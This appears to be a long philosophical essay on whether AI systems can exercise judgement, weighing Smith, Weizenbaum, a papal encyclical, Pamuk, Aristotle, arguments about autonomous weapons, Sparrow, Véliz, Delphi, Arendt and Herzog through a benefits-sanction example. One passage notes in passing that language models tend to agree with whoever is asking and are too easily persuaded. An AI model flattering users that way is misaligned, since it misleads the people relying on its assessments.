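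A system that judges must also distinguish the actual from the merely possible, and both from the impossible. An official deciding whether Ada had a good reason considers what she could have done, such as ringing the jobcentre between calls to the electricity supplier. If the file records her attending interviews in Leeds and Plymouth at the same hour, the official will not accept that she did both. Schrier's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* reports that, in Smith's view, no existing algorithm could balk at an impossible input.

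Finally, the system has to care what is actual and what is merely possible. Smith borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn. A system could sort the actual from the possible as an exercise and still be reckoning. Smith thinks a judging mind must care about getting the world right, and that this concern unites the other conditions.

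The book appeared three years before ChatGPT, and as a list of things a system must be able to do, some of its conditions have held up better than others. A plain database will accept Leeds and Plymouth, but a current language model will usually point out the contradiction. If someone describes the trick with the USB stick, the model can explain that the file went to the wrong stick, and with access to the office's records it can check whether the receptionist made a mistake. Smith could reply that these are only more impressive reckonings, because nothing holds the model to the truth except its training and its users. That reply depends on wider arguments about understanding and consciousness. It also makes the lack of judgement a matter of how the system gets its answers, rather than something a test could reveal.

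Caring is harder to define. Schrier describes it as having skin in the game, and suggests that a machine may lack a body to suffer the consequences more than it lacks brains. Animals attend to the world because those that get it badly wrong tend to die, but suffering the consequences is an odd requirement for officials and judges. Ada bears the consequences of her sanction, while the official gets the same salary either way. If he stood to gain or lose by the decision, his manager would take him off the case. Smith's own word "dispassionate" also suggests detachment. The stake that judgement needs must therefore be a concern to get the case right, generally without a personal interest in the result.

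Smith allows that a machine could have judgement. According to Schrier, Smith is sympathetic to materialist accounts of the mind and says several times that his arguments do not rule out genuine artificial intelligence. He objects to AI "as currently conceived". He thinks more data and computing power would not give such AI judgement, but a different kind of artificial system might have it. His argument would therefore no longer support a ban if engineers built a machine with the right commitments.

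It is unclear how anyone would recognise such a machine. Keer admires Smith but could not tell where the book describes a specific mechanism and where it leaves room for a theory nobody has yet. The writer David Chapman, who had not read the book, guessed in a comment on her post that we have no clear understanding of what actually caring about the world could mean, but he still thought the observation was important.

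### Conscience and responsibility in the encyclical

In paragraphs 99 and 102–103 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not judge good and evil. He also warns that responsibility gets lost when people hand decisions over to them. The Vatican released the document on 25 May 2026. Leo XIV had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

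The first claim is about what machines are, and the second is about what happens to people and institutions. The two are easy to confuse because a being without a conscience seems poorly suited to bear responsibility. In Catholic teaching, conscience belongs to the human person, so a model would not acquire one by scoring higher on an ethics test. The second claim, by contrast, could be true in one office and false in another.

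Either claim can hold without the other. A program that calculates benefit awards has no conscience, but responsibility need not disappear if a named officer has to answer for its mistakes. Responsibility can also disappear where everybody has a conscience, as when six officials each initial a file and none thinks of the decision as his own. And if engineers somehow built a machine with a conscience, its owners might find it convenient to blame the machine.

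Weizenbaum also made the second claim. Buchanan reports Weizenbaum's worry that managers and physicians do not feel responsible for decisions made by programs, partly because nobody understands the basis for them. A law could address this worry by naming the person responsible for each decision and giving that person the means to check it, but it would not address the claim about conscience.

Buchanan noticed a weakness in appeals to conscience, such as Weizenbaum's advice that scientists should listen to their inner voice. We do not know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he consulted it need not make us feel safer. A religious reader could say that a person with a bad conscience can repent, while a machine cannot. But the possibility that an official may later repent offers only modest protection to the claimant whose money he stopped.

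### Pamuk's objections

In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) accepts that Smith's ideal may be a good account of genuine intelligence, but she doubts that it tells us where to use machines.

Pamuk's first reason is that people often fail to exercise judgement. Smith admits this, and even takes comfort in our complaints about the low standard of public debate, since they show that we still remember the norm. Pamuk does not find that reassuring. If people seldom use their capacity for judgement, having it is a weak reason to keep them in charge, and she proposes comparing the errors that people and machines make. Smith's own rule is to use a system without genuine intelligence only when we are prepared to take responsibility for every inferential step and every piece of data in it. Nobody can inspect each step in a network with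 billions of parameters, so following the rule literally would mean giving up most of today's systems, even for jobs Smith might think harmless.

Pamuk also points out that some schools of ethics would not accept the ideal. Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, which makes ethics a maximisation problem, and machines may be better than we are at solving such problems. Thomas Hobbes defined reason as "nothing but reckoning". Pamuk thinks even some followers of John Rawls might let an algorithm apply his difference principle, which permits inequalities only where they benefit the worst off.

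This shows that Smith's view needs a defence he doesn't give it, but the utilitarian still has to keep part of it. Maximising well-being, rather than figures labelled "well-being", requires somebody to notice when the figures no longer reflect how people are doing. This relies on Smith's distinction between a thing and its representation. A utilitarian wouldn't need the system to care, provided that something else made it check the figures.

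The book also offers no way to tell which tasks need judgement, though Smith is "terrified" that we will give such tasks to machines. Pamuk remarks that many jobs require something closer to reckoning from people, and that a task may start to look like reckoning only after a machine does it well. She suggests that a political account of judgement might draw the line better. For Ada, Smith's definition does little to separate whether she had a good reason from how much to deduct.

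Pamuk's last objection is that definitions of intelligence have shifted as machines have gained abilities. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries people took feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet held that calculation was the basis of all intellectual operations. Once machines could calculate, people came to see it as a mindless chore. In the 1920s fourteen experts defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking, problem solving, adapting to new environments and the capacity to learn. Machines now do all of these to an impressive degree, and newer definitions emphasise what they still cannot do. The pattern is suspicious, but it does not refute Smith. People may have learned from calculating machines that arithmetic was never the important part of intelligence. Smith also likens judgement to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the trained ability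 to see what matters and act on it, and that idea long predates computers, so it was not devised to exclude them.

Not all of these objections apply to the other two critics. The charge of shifting definitions mostly does not, since Weizenbaum set no upper limit on machine intelligence in 1976 and the doctrine of conscience is far older than computers. Human failure does not refute them either, because a careless official has still had a human life and still has a conscience. But it does weaken the argument from those facts to a ban on delegating decisions to machines, unless the claimant benefits from having a human decide, even a careless one.

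The lack of a test is most serious for Weizenbaum. He gives examples and a phrase about respect, understanding and love, but otherwise leaves people to rely on their inner voices. McCarthy jokingly asked how a poor graduate student could be sure of not committing an obscenity, and the objection is fair. The encyclical's prohibition on delegating lethal force is much easier to apply, though it does not settle whether benefit sanctions may be delegated. The utilitarian and the Hobbesian would reject all three accounts. That need not trouble a pope writing to believers, but a government that turned the encyclical's premise into law would need reasons that citizens outside the Church could accept.

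### An official who does not care

Suppose a decision maker stopped caring about claimants years ago. Late on a Friday, with forty files left, he reads the note of Ada's call, sees that a reasonable person with that letter in her hand could easily have forgotten the jobcentre, records a good reason and opens the next file. His decision and the reasons he gives for it are correct.

He has exercised judgement in the basic sense. If Smith denied this, he would have to accept that Ada is not guaranteed any judgement even with a human in charge, and that everyone in an office may only be reckoning on a bad Friday.

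Smith could give a better answer. The official is indifferent to Ada, but he cares about the truth. If he learned that the disconnection letter belonged to another claimant, he would reopen the file. Caring in this minimal sense doesn't require warmth, and it probably makes decisions more reliable than warmth does. An official who felt for Ada because she reminded him of his sister might be less fair to Jeremy.

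But thin caring looks a lot like a disposition to check and correct, and researchers could test a machine for that. They could slip another claimant's letter into a hundred files and count how often the system notices it, asks about it and changes its decision. If the system did as well as good officials do, a defender of Smith could still insist that nothing mattered to it while it was checking. He would then have to explain what Ada lost as a result, given that she didn't matter to the official either.

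Weizenbaum's view counts against the official as well as the machine. Weizenbaum allowed that a surgeon must keep a psychological distance while cutting, but thought he should still inwardly hold on to the patient as a whole person. He wrote that many surgeons lose this and come to see everyone, themselves most of all, as objects. The same has happened to the official with forty files. One could still prefer him to a machine because he might recover, perhaps when faced with a bad enough case, but that possibility made no difference to Ada's file.

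The encyclical's claim about responsibility best accounts for the bored official. He can still be made to explain his decision to a manager or a tribunal, and he can lose his job over it. He doesn't have to care about Ada for this to work, but the institution must be able to find out who made the decision and hold that person to account. Under the 1998 Act, the officer in charge of a computer is responsible only for its operation, not for its decision about Ada.

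## Moral judgement as practical wisdom and acting for reasons

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake, and acts from a settled character. By this standard, the bored official who records Ada's good reason mainly to clear his desk does the right thing, but not virtuously. Several philosophers argue that even a machine that did the right thing could never do it virtuously.

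### Seeing what matters

Aristotle thought people needed practical wisdom, or phronesis, to see what matters in a case, because general advice is right only most of the time. He remarked that anyone can get angry, but that it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree, at the right time and for the right purpose. *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021) uses a description that also fits cases where several considerations conflict. For example, a doctor may have to choose between telling a patient her test results now, which honesty favours, and waiting until her daughter arrives, which kindness favours.

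Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry but do not seem to become practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases and takes long experience. People become just by doing just acts, at first because a parent insists. In time they come to enjoy acting justly and feel uncomfortable when they don't. These feelings also help them notice things. A nurse who feels uneasy about a cheerful patient may look again and find he is hiding pain.

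A machine with no life of its own seems unable to learn in this way. Nothing it does turns out well or badly for it, so it cannot come to enjoy fairness or regret cruelty. Groff and Symons (2023) chose to test machines against Aristotle's account partly because full virtue, as he understood it, is not easily captured by an algorithm. Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, argue that virtue means doing the right things, with the right feelings and in the right way. They conclude that a social robot can behave as a virtuous person would but cannot be virtuous.

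If virtue by definition includes feelings, this conclusion is hard to avoid for any machine that has none. But the nurse's ability to notice hidden pain is only one part of virtue. She learned it by living among people, and showing that nothing could learn it another way would take a further argument. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, complains that critics often leave it unclear whether they deny that machines can be full moral agents or that they can even be "functionally moral", a more limited status. Someone deciding whether to use a machine in a hospital needs to know which claim the critics are making.

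Defenders of artificial phronesis begin by arguing that robots need it. According to Sullins, in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, designers have to solve the problem or their project of bringing robots into daily life will fail. Okamoto (2023), defending virtuous robots in *Clockwork Courage*, argues that a robot whose work affects people's well-being needs some mechanism to regulate what it does. This need doesn't prove that anyone can build a virtuous robot. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* describes a possible route, in which virtue develops through stages of growing sensitivity and self-control and includes perception, imagination and foresight as well as behaviour. This makes virtue a matter of degree, so a machine might develop some of it, though Aristotle would probably say that a machine without feelings was not developing towards virtue.

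### The codifiability argument

Most objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, concern faults that engineers might fix. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted objections that no improvement could remove. One of them runs:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
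2. Nobody can codify moral judgement, even in principle.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has wide support. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct to hold without exceptions.

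The first premise is much weaker. In *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher notes that the three philosophers spend little time on it. He replies that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. He adds that engineers might one day emulate a human brain without codifying anything. The point about learning looked speculative when he made it, but language models now give moral advice that no programmer wrote down, so the first premise is false as it stands. The rule regress does not apply to learned systems for the same reason.

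As a fallback, Purves and colleagues suggest that moral judgement may require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together, and they think a computer could have none of these. But this argument does not depend on whether morality can be codified. A language model can also make a decent attempt at this adjustment, since it will often revise a principle when someone offers a counterexample.

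In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that the halting problem puts moral reasoning beyond machines that infer moral principles from cases. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This rules out a general method that never fails, but a program can still settle many particular cases. An engineer can also set a time limit, just as a hospital ethics committee has to decide in time to treat the patient. Nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either.

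Burri (2018), quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, avoids the dispute over codifiability by arguing that a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral deliberator if a conscientious commander deploys it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship in empty sea might meet this requirement, but one in a crowded town would not, so the argument applies to far fewer weapons than armies may want.

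Danaher also asks what follows if the codifiability argument succeeds. He imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks a wrong target 5 per cent of the time. It would be strange to prefer the soldier simply because he has moral judgement. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions, and offer a second argument that does not depend on how many errors are made.

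### The right-reasons argument

Suppose a machine follows the correct moral theory perfectly and attacks only legitimate targets. Purves and colleagues still object:

1. Other things being equal, it is wrong to send into war an agent that decides whom to kill but does not act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude, such as believing that something counts in favour of the act or wanting what the act will bring about.
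3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So an autonomous weapon does not act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing.
5. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to send one into war.

They support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers, whom Madock (2024) also discusses in *Robot warfare*. Racist Soldier fights in a just war and kills only people he may lawfully kill, but he does it out of hatred. Sociopathic Soldier is unmoved by killing. Most people would be unhappy to see an army deploy either man. The machine resembles Sociopathic Soldier, since it has no hatred.

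Some of this unease surely comes from the suspicion that a man who feels nothing will do something terrible once his officers stop watching. To test the premise, one has to suppose that he never will. The unease then weakens, though for many people it doesn't vanish.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (Young, 2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal. Ordinary troops will probably act for the right reasons, but some will not, and Young argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable. This argument works if acting from hatred is much worse than acting for no reason at all. Purves and colleagues could answer that an army can try to discharge racist soldiers, whereas all its machines would lack the right reasons.

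Madock replies with a thought experiment in which nations agree to settle their wars by sending only robots to fight in an area without civilians, and nobody is hurt. Madock thinks such a war must be permissible, but the robots still wouldn't act for the right reasons, so the right-reasons argument would wrongly imply that it is impermissible. This reply seems too quick, because Purves and colleagues object to machines making life-or-death decisions, and these robots make none. Their objection is also only *pro tanto*, and they say that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

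Purves and colleagues' own discussion of landmines weakens their argument more. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A smarter mine could tell soldiers from children, but it would then be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons. They accept that this is a serious objection to the smarter mine but not to the ordinary one. They add that it must be weighed against other considerations, and that a mine able to pick out legitimate targets would be morally better in that respect. The children's lives surely outweigh the objection. But it is odd that a mine should acquire a moral fault by sparing children, which suggests that a machine's lack of reasons matters mainly when it replaces a person who would have had them.

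That condition often holds outside war. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) extends the concern to decisions about distributing benefits and burdens, which would include Ada's sanction.

### Sparrow on whose decision it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that ethics is personal in a way that mathematics and engineering are not. He imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If treatment continues, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If it stops, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly.

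Sparrow contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to repair his car. Sparrow thinks Brian and Charles are sensible but Adam is foolish, because the decision about his father remains his whatever advice he takes, and any remorse he feels will be about what he did. A friend who had faced the same choice could offer him something the app could not. Her life would give weight to her words, and he could see from her face and manner whether she meant them. Sparrow concludes that machines have no such moral authority, and that their decisions are not decisions *for them*, since nobody can make sense of a machine whose life is blighted by guilt.

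The example persuasively shows that Adam acts foolishly, but he would be just as foolish to let a panel of wise professors decide for him and then think no more about it. His mistake is to hand over a decision that belongs to him, whoever receives it.

Public decisions usually work differently. If the official handling Ada's file falls ill, a colleague can take it over, and nobody thinks the wrong person is deciding. Benefit law aims for the same result whoever decides. Sparrow's point about remorse is stronger, because an official who wrongly stopped someone's money ought to be troubled by it. For weapons, cars and finance, Sparrow concludes that it is designers and users who face the ethical questions and take responsibility for what the machine does. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high enough, which is a weaker conclusion than his title might suggest.

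### Véliz and the functional view

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a "mind-less morality". They counted a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. They counted it as a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil. They distinguished accountability, being the source of the good or evil, from responsibility, which also requires the relevant intentions. A program that learned from its cases and wrongly sanctioned Ada could therefore be accountable but not to blame.

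Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects this view. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of their functions, and that neither can be a moral agent. She argues that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons and answer to others for its conduct. To do this, it must understand what harm is, which requires having felt pain. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move, but Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain moves for that reason.

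People born unable to feel physical pain complicate the example, because they can understand perfectly well why they should get off someone's foot. Véliz could reply that they know fear, grief and disappointment, and she allows that people can sympathise with pains they have never had. Her claim must then be that some suffering is necessary, though not the same suffering, which makes it harder to say what the suffering contributes.

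Some of Véliz's other evidence is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. She also warned that algorithms pursue proxies. For example, a programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then more exceptions for other cases. Current language models don't need such exceptions, and they often change their answers when a user points out something they missed. Véliz can still say that a model doesn't care about the child, but she can no longer cite its behaviour as proof.

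The computer ethicist James Moor allowed for intermediate cases by distinguishing four kinds of machine: those whose actions merely have ethical effects, those with safety built in, "explicit" ethical agents that can identify and work through moral problems, and "full" ethical agents that also have consciousness and free will. Véliz argues that only full agents can be explicit ones, because identifying a moral problem and responding properly to it requires feeling. Language models are already a counterexample if "identify" means picking out the morally important facts in a description, but she may be right if it means appreciating why those facts matter.

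She also has a practical worry that treating algorithms as moral agents lets their designers and owners escape responsibility. Punishing a robot would be only for show, since a thing that values nothing cannot be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead takes a functional view of blame, on which a military robot that sometimes errs should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. That could be useful engineering, but a family whose son the robot killed by mistake would hardly accept a software correction as an apology, and Véliz is right that they would want a person to answer for it.

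### Delphi

Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, put the functional approach into practice on a large scale. A user typed a short description of an act, and the model returned a moral verdict. It could also answer yes-or-no questions and pick the worse of two acts. The team trained it on situations paired with human judgements from five existing datasets. All five drew at least partly on Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

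Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticised both Delphi's data and the idea behind it. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which confuses a health risk with a wrong. For Mormons, its output was that they should not drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Where their backgrounds were known, the workers who supplied judgements for the underlying datasets were mostly white and living in the United States.

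Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is to averaging moral opinions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average guess can come very close, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. An average of moral opinions has no such check and will tend to reproduce majority prejudice. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which is widespread in parts of Europe. Jiang and colleagues called their project descriptive, but telling a user "you shouldn't" is prescriptive. Moral views also improve through argument, as they did over slavery, and Delphi gave people no way to argue with it.

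Current models differ from Delphi in ways that bear on these complaints. They learn from far more varied text than Delphi's five datasets, and some developers also train them on written reasons for behaving in certain ways. A current model will normally treat the soy milk question as a medical matter. Delphi had one sentence to go on and usually returned a few words, whereas a current model can ask for missing facts, set out the opposing views on a disputed question, and reconsider when the user objects.

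The objection about majorities still applies, because people supply the text and the developer chooses the guidance, so a widely shared prejudice could survive training. A user can argue with the model, but that usually changes only the one conversation. Talat and colleagues would rather have developers build in safeguards, as carmakers fit seat belts, than try to make machines reason morally. This advice is sensible for a car, but harder to follow for a system that runs someone's affairs. Sparrow mentions a digital assistant whose owner asks it to deceive his partner about his calendar. Whether the assistant complies or refuses, it has acted on some view about lying, and somebody had to train it one way or the other.

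### Two doctors

Two doctors each treat a patient with pneumonia and prescribe the right antibiotic at the right dose. Dr Shah does so because she cares about her patient, while Dr Lewis does so from habit, with his mind elsewhere. If the right-reasons argument applies to medicine, something is wrong with Lewis's treatment even though his patient recovers just as well.

Whether the patient has a complaint against Lewis depends on his habit. Suppose he would have written the same prescription even if her notes had recorded an allergy to the drug. She has no allergy, so he does her no harm, but she can fairly complain that he took an easily avoidable risk with her life. Now suppose his habit includes reading the notes and stopping to think whenever something looks unusual. Then it is hard to see what she could complain about. No medical regulator would discipline Lewis for thinking about lunch,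 although the patient might prefer Shah, and Shah deserves more credit.

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people can have a duty to do something but never a duty to do it from a particular motive, because nobody can summon a motive at will. If so, the patient is owed the right treatment from someone who would have noticed a reason to change it, and an explanation if she asks. Lewis provides all of this without the motive, and a machine could too. A hospital could check by altering the notes and seeing whether the prescription changed.

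The answer is different if the antibiotics fail and she is dying. In 1976 Michael Stocker described a hospital patient who learns that a friend has visited him purely out of duty. The patient is disappointed because he wanted his friend's affection. A dying woman may likewise want somebody to be sorry that she is dying, and neither Lewis nor a machine can give her that by saying the right words.

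Killing in war fits neither case neatly. A soldier gains nothing from his killer's good motives, but his family might reasonably want to know that someone had thought his death was necessary. A commander who sent an autonomous weapon could tell them why he ordered the mission, though perhaps not why the weapon killed their son.

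## Political judgement as thinking from other people's standpoints

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that nobody could judge a political question alone, the way a doctor can decide how to treat pneumonia. Political questions concern other people too, so a good opinion has to consider how the matter looks from their standpoints. On this account, a machine might handle single cases well and still lack political judgement because of its position among people.

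### Plurality, natality and judgement

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt based her account of politics on two facts about human beings. Plurality is the fact that people are equal, which lets them understand one another, and also distinct, which gives them a reason to talk. The other fact is natality, which is why people can begin things nobody could have predicted. For Arendt, politics happens where people speak and act in front of one another and start something together.

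Arendt adapted her idea of judgement from Kant's reflective judgement. In her essay "Truth and Politics" (1967), she described its political form, representative thinking, in which a person forms an opinion by imagining the standpoints of people who are absent. That person does not have to share their feelings or agree with the majority, but does have to set private interests aside and consider the matter, as herself, from positions she does not occupy. In lectures from the 1960s, Arendt gave the example of a slum dwelling. Someone who looks at it can imagine having to live there and conclude that it is wretched, even if the tenants have been there so long that they no longer notice.

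Arendt contrasted judgement with calculation in "Lying in Politics" (1971), her essay on the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's leaked history of the Vietnam War. Many of the war's planners came from universities and think tanks and liked formulas and percentages. In a March 1965 memo, one of them, John McNaughton, described American aims as 70 per cent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent keeping territory out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent giving the South Vietnamese a better life. Arendt wrote that "the problem-solvers did not judge; they calculated." She complained that they ignored accurate intelligence about Vietnam because they had no use for it in their theories.

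In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum drew on Arendt's doubts about formal analyses of politics. But the planners she described were people with the ordinary ability to judge, so her remark describes a way of deciding that people can fall into. It would take a separate argument to show whether a machine could decide in any other way.

### What Herzog finds missing

In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, Lisa Herzog argues that algorithmic decisions have no room for plurality, natality or judgement. To illustrate plurality, she imagines book lovers who meet in a shop, argue about a bestseller, recommend novels to one another and end up founding a book club. A shop's software also recommends books, but it does so by comparing a customer's age, location and past purchases with those of other customers. In Arendt's terms, it deals with *what* people are and not with *who* they are, and more data would only give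 it finer categories.

Herzog understands judgement as an open exchange in which people try to persuade one another and answer for what they say. She thinks it makes no sense to try to convince an algorithm. Anyone who wants a different result can only game the system by guessing which inputs will produce that result.

That last point is now as outdated as Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm. Ada might persuade a language model too easily, because models tend to agree with whoever is asking, and persuading someone means little if they could not have resisted. The point about plurality has lasted better, though it also counts against much human administration. An official reading a note of Ada's call also knows her only as a handful of facts. This is defensible, because he should treat her differently from Jeremy only where the relevant facts differ.

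Herzog would give algorithms tasks with settled aims, clear criteria of success and well-established facts, which might leave people more time for discussion. She would have people keep the decisions in which the standard categories may not fit, the existing pattern may be wrong, or the aim itself is open to debate. Her main example is social work, because a social worker and a client often have to find out together what the help is supposed to achieve. She also allows for mixed arrangements. A program could collect many individual judgements and show the pattern in them, provided that people then decide what to make of it.

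By these criteria, a person should decide Ada's case, though it isn't obvious that it should be the official who has it now. Herzog thinks a diverse group talking face to face will often judge a particular case better than one person with their own biases. Convening such a group for missed interviews would be far too expensive, but an appeal tribunal with several members comes close to one.

Herzog also worries that algorithms can take away occasions for officials to talk to each other. This loss tends to be left out of the argument from judgement, which is about decisions taken one at a time. Suppose a team of officials meets every morning to share out cases and discuss them, and then a program takes over the sharing out. The officials still decide every case, but they have lost the meeting where one of them might have said that half these sanctions were pointless, and another might have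 agreed. Herzog expects executives to keep such occasions while junior staff and the people they serve lose them.

### Can a system trained on the past begin anything?

Critics base their most ambitious argument on natality. They argue that a trained system cannot make a political beginning, because it projects patterns from old data and a political beginning breaks with them. Herzog quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's remark that big-data processes "codify the past", and adds that algorithms might find new means but cannot find new ends. For example, Herzog says that no program could have initiated the shift in the treatment of drug addiction from seeing it as a merely medical problem to taking people's social circumstances into account, because that change took human agency and political struggle.

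Portugal's drug law is a more concrete case for testing the argument. In the late 1990s the country had a severe heroin problem, and its government asked a committee of experts what to do. The committee recommended decriminalising drug possession for personal use. Since July 2001, people caught with a small supply have gone before a local commission instead of a criminal court.

A risk score fitted to Portuguese court records might have predicted who would offend again, but its possible outputs did not include "stop prosecuting", so the argument is sound for systems of that kind.

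A language model trained on everything in print by 1998, however, would have had years of argument to draw on from doctors, campaigners and some foreign governments about needle exchanges, tolerance of cannabis and treatment in place of punishment. If asked for a policy, it could have combined these ideas and produced a defence of the result, which is roughly what the committee did. Reforms that break with a country's practice seldom break with everything ever written. The premise that a beginning departs from the past is true of what governments had done, but the training data would also have included what people had proposed.

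The model could not have carried the law through parliament, persuaded the police to cooperate, or risked a career on the outcome. Herzog is right that this took people. But a retired civil servant who made the same proposal in a letter to a newspaper would not have begun anything either, unless someone with power took it up. Both the model and the letter-writer lack a position from which to act, though their ideas may still be new.

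Recent versions of the argument allow that machines can do more. In *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, grants that AI now produces new knowledge, and cites an OpenAI model that solved in less than a week a mathematical problem that had defeated people for decades. So Herzog's remark that AI mostly recombines established patterns into mediocre versions of the same thing no longer holds in general. Palfrey argues instead that AI cannot decide which questions are worth asking or what kind of future to build.

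"Decide" can mean forming a view about what matters or committing to a course of action. If a town council asked a model which local problems the council had neglected, the model would probably return a sensible list, in order of importance, with reasons. That looks like deciding in the first sense. It isn't deciding in the second sense, because the list doesn't commit the town to any of the items. The same would be true if a consultant had handed in the list.

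### Describing a standpoint and having one

Language models seem at first to be good at representative thinking. Suppose ministers are considering whether to make claimants attend interviews every week instead of every fortnight. Within a minute, a model can describe how this would look to a single parent, a jobcentre clerk, an employer who needs staff at short notice and a taxpayer who resents the benefits system. It may well include people the ministers had forgotten.

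Arendt would probably not have counted this as judgement yet. She describes a person who starts from their own standpoint, considers other people's, and forms an opinion they are prepared to defend to those people. A model will give an opinion if asked, but it may give a different one when another minister words the question differently. Better training could make its opinions more consistent, but it still wouldn't have a place among the people who will live under the rule. It is also unclear how much of a place a well-paid minister has among them.

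Researchers can check separately whether the description is accurate by asking the people it describes. Ada might say that weekly interviews would be fine if somebody sent her a reminder the day before. If the model had predicted that, it would have described her standpoint correctly, but nobody would have consulted her. She can change her mind after hearing from the clerk, and she can refuse, complain to her MP or vote against the government. For much the same reason, a perfect forecast of an election would not justify cancelling it.

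This is a good argument for hearing from the people affected, but it applies to human experts as well as machines. A sociologist who has spent thirty years interviewing single parents cannot consent to anything on Ada's behalf. A minister can still learn a great deal that is useful from the sociologist, or from a model.

### A standard few citizens meet

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, in *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022), builds on Arendt and on a tradition going back to Aristotle, in which people acquire judgement through political dealings with one another. To have judgement on this view, an AI would have to grasp that there is a world, as Smith requires, and also recognise that world as shared and engage with how others see it. Coeckelbergh also worries about how machines affect human judgement. People who receive an opaque recommendation backed by statistics may feel that they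 can only follow it. He compares this to the thoughtlessness that Arendt saw in Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps.

Coeckelbergh admits that political judgement is rare among humans, since for many citizens politics is a narrow calculation of self-interest based on incomplete information. Pamuk, who made the same complaint about Smith's ideal, adds that an ideal that gives political activity such a central role may be unavoidably elitist.

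She does see one use for it, in deciding which tasks need judgement, a question Smith left open. Political decisions would need judgement, while reckoning would be enough for purely technical ones. But Coeckelbergh holds that questions about AI are almost always political. If so, nearly all of them need judgement, and the distinction no longer helps to sort them. Herzog has a similar difficulty with facts. She would let programs encode what is firmly established, but notes that people also dispute where established fact ends and opinion begins.

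Pamuk's worry also implies that judging badly isn't enough reason to exclude a machine from political decisions. A man who votes for whichever party promises cheaper petrol, without a thought for anyone else, fails Arendt's test, yet nobody proposes to take away his vote. His right to take part in the decision evidently doesn't rest on how well he judges. A defender of Arendt could answer that the ideal applies to institutions more than to individuals. Juries and public hearings make people hear standpoints they would never have sought out, and a selfish voter may judge better in a jury room than at home.

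### Abiri on belonging to a community

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri bases his argument on membership in a community instead of skill. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that law gets its authority from a two-way relationship between judges and their community. Judges speak for the community and commit themselves to living in it as their rulings help to shape it, while its members discuss, contest and affirm what the judges do. An AI cannot take part in this relationship because it cannot be a member of the community. Abiri takes this point from the constitutional lawyer Robert Post, who compares AI decisions to those of a jury that polls the neighbourhood instead of deciding what is reasonable.

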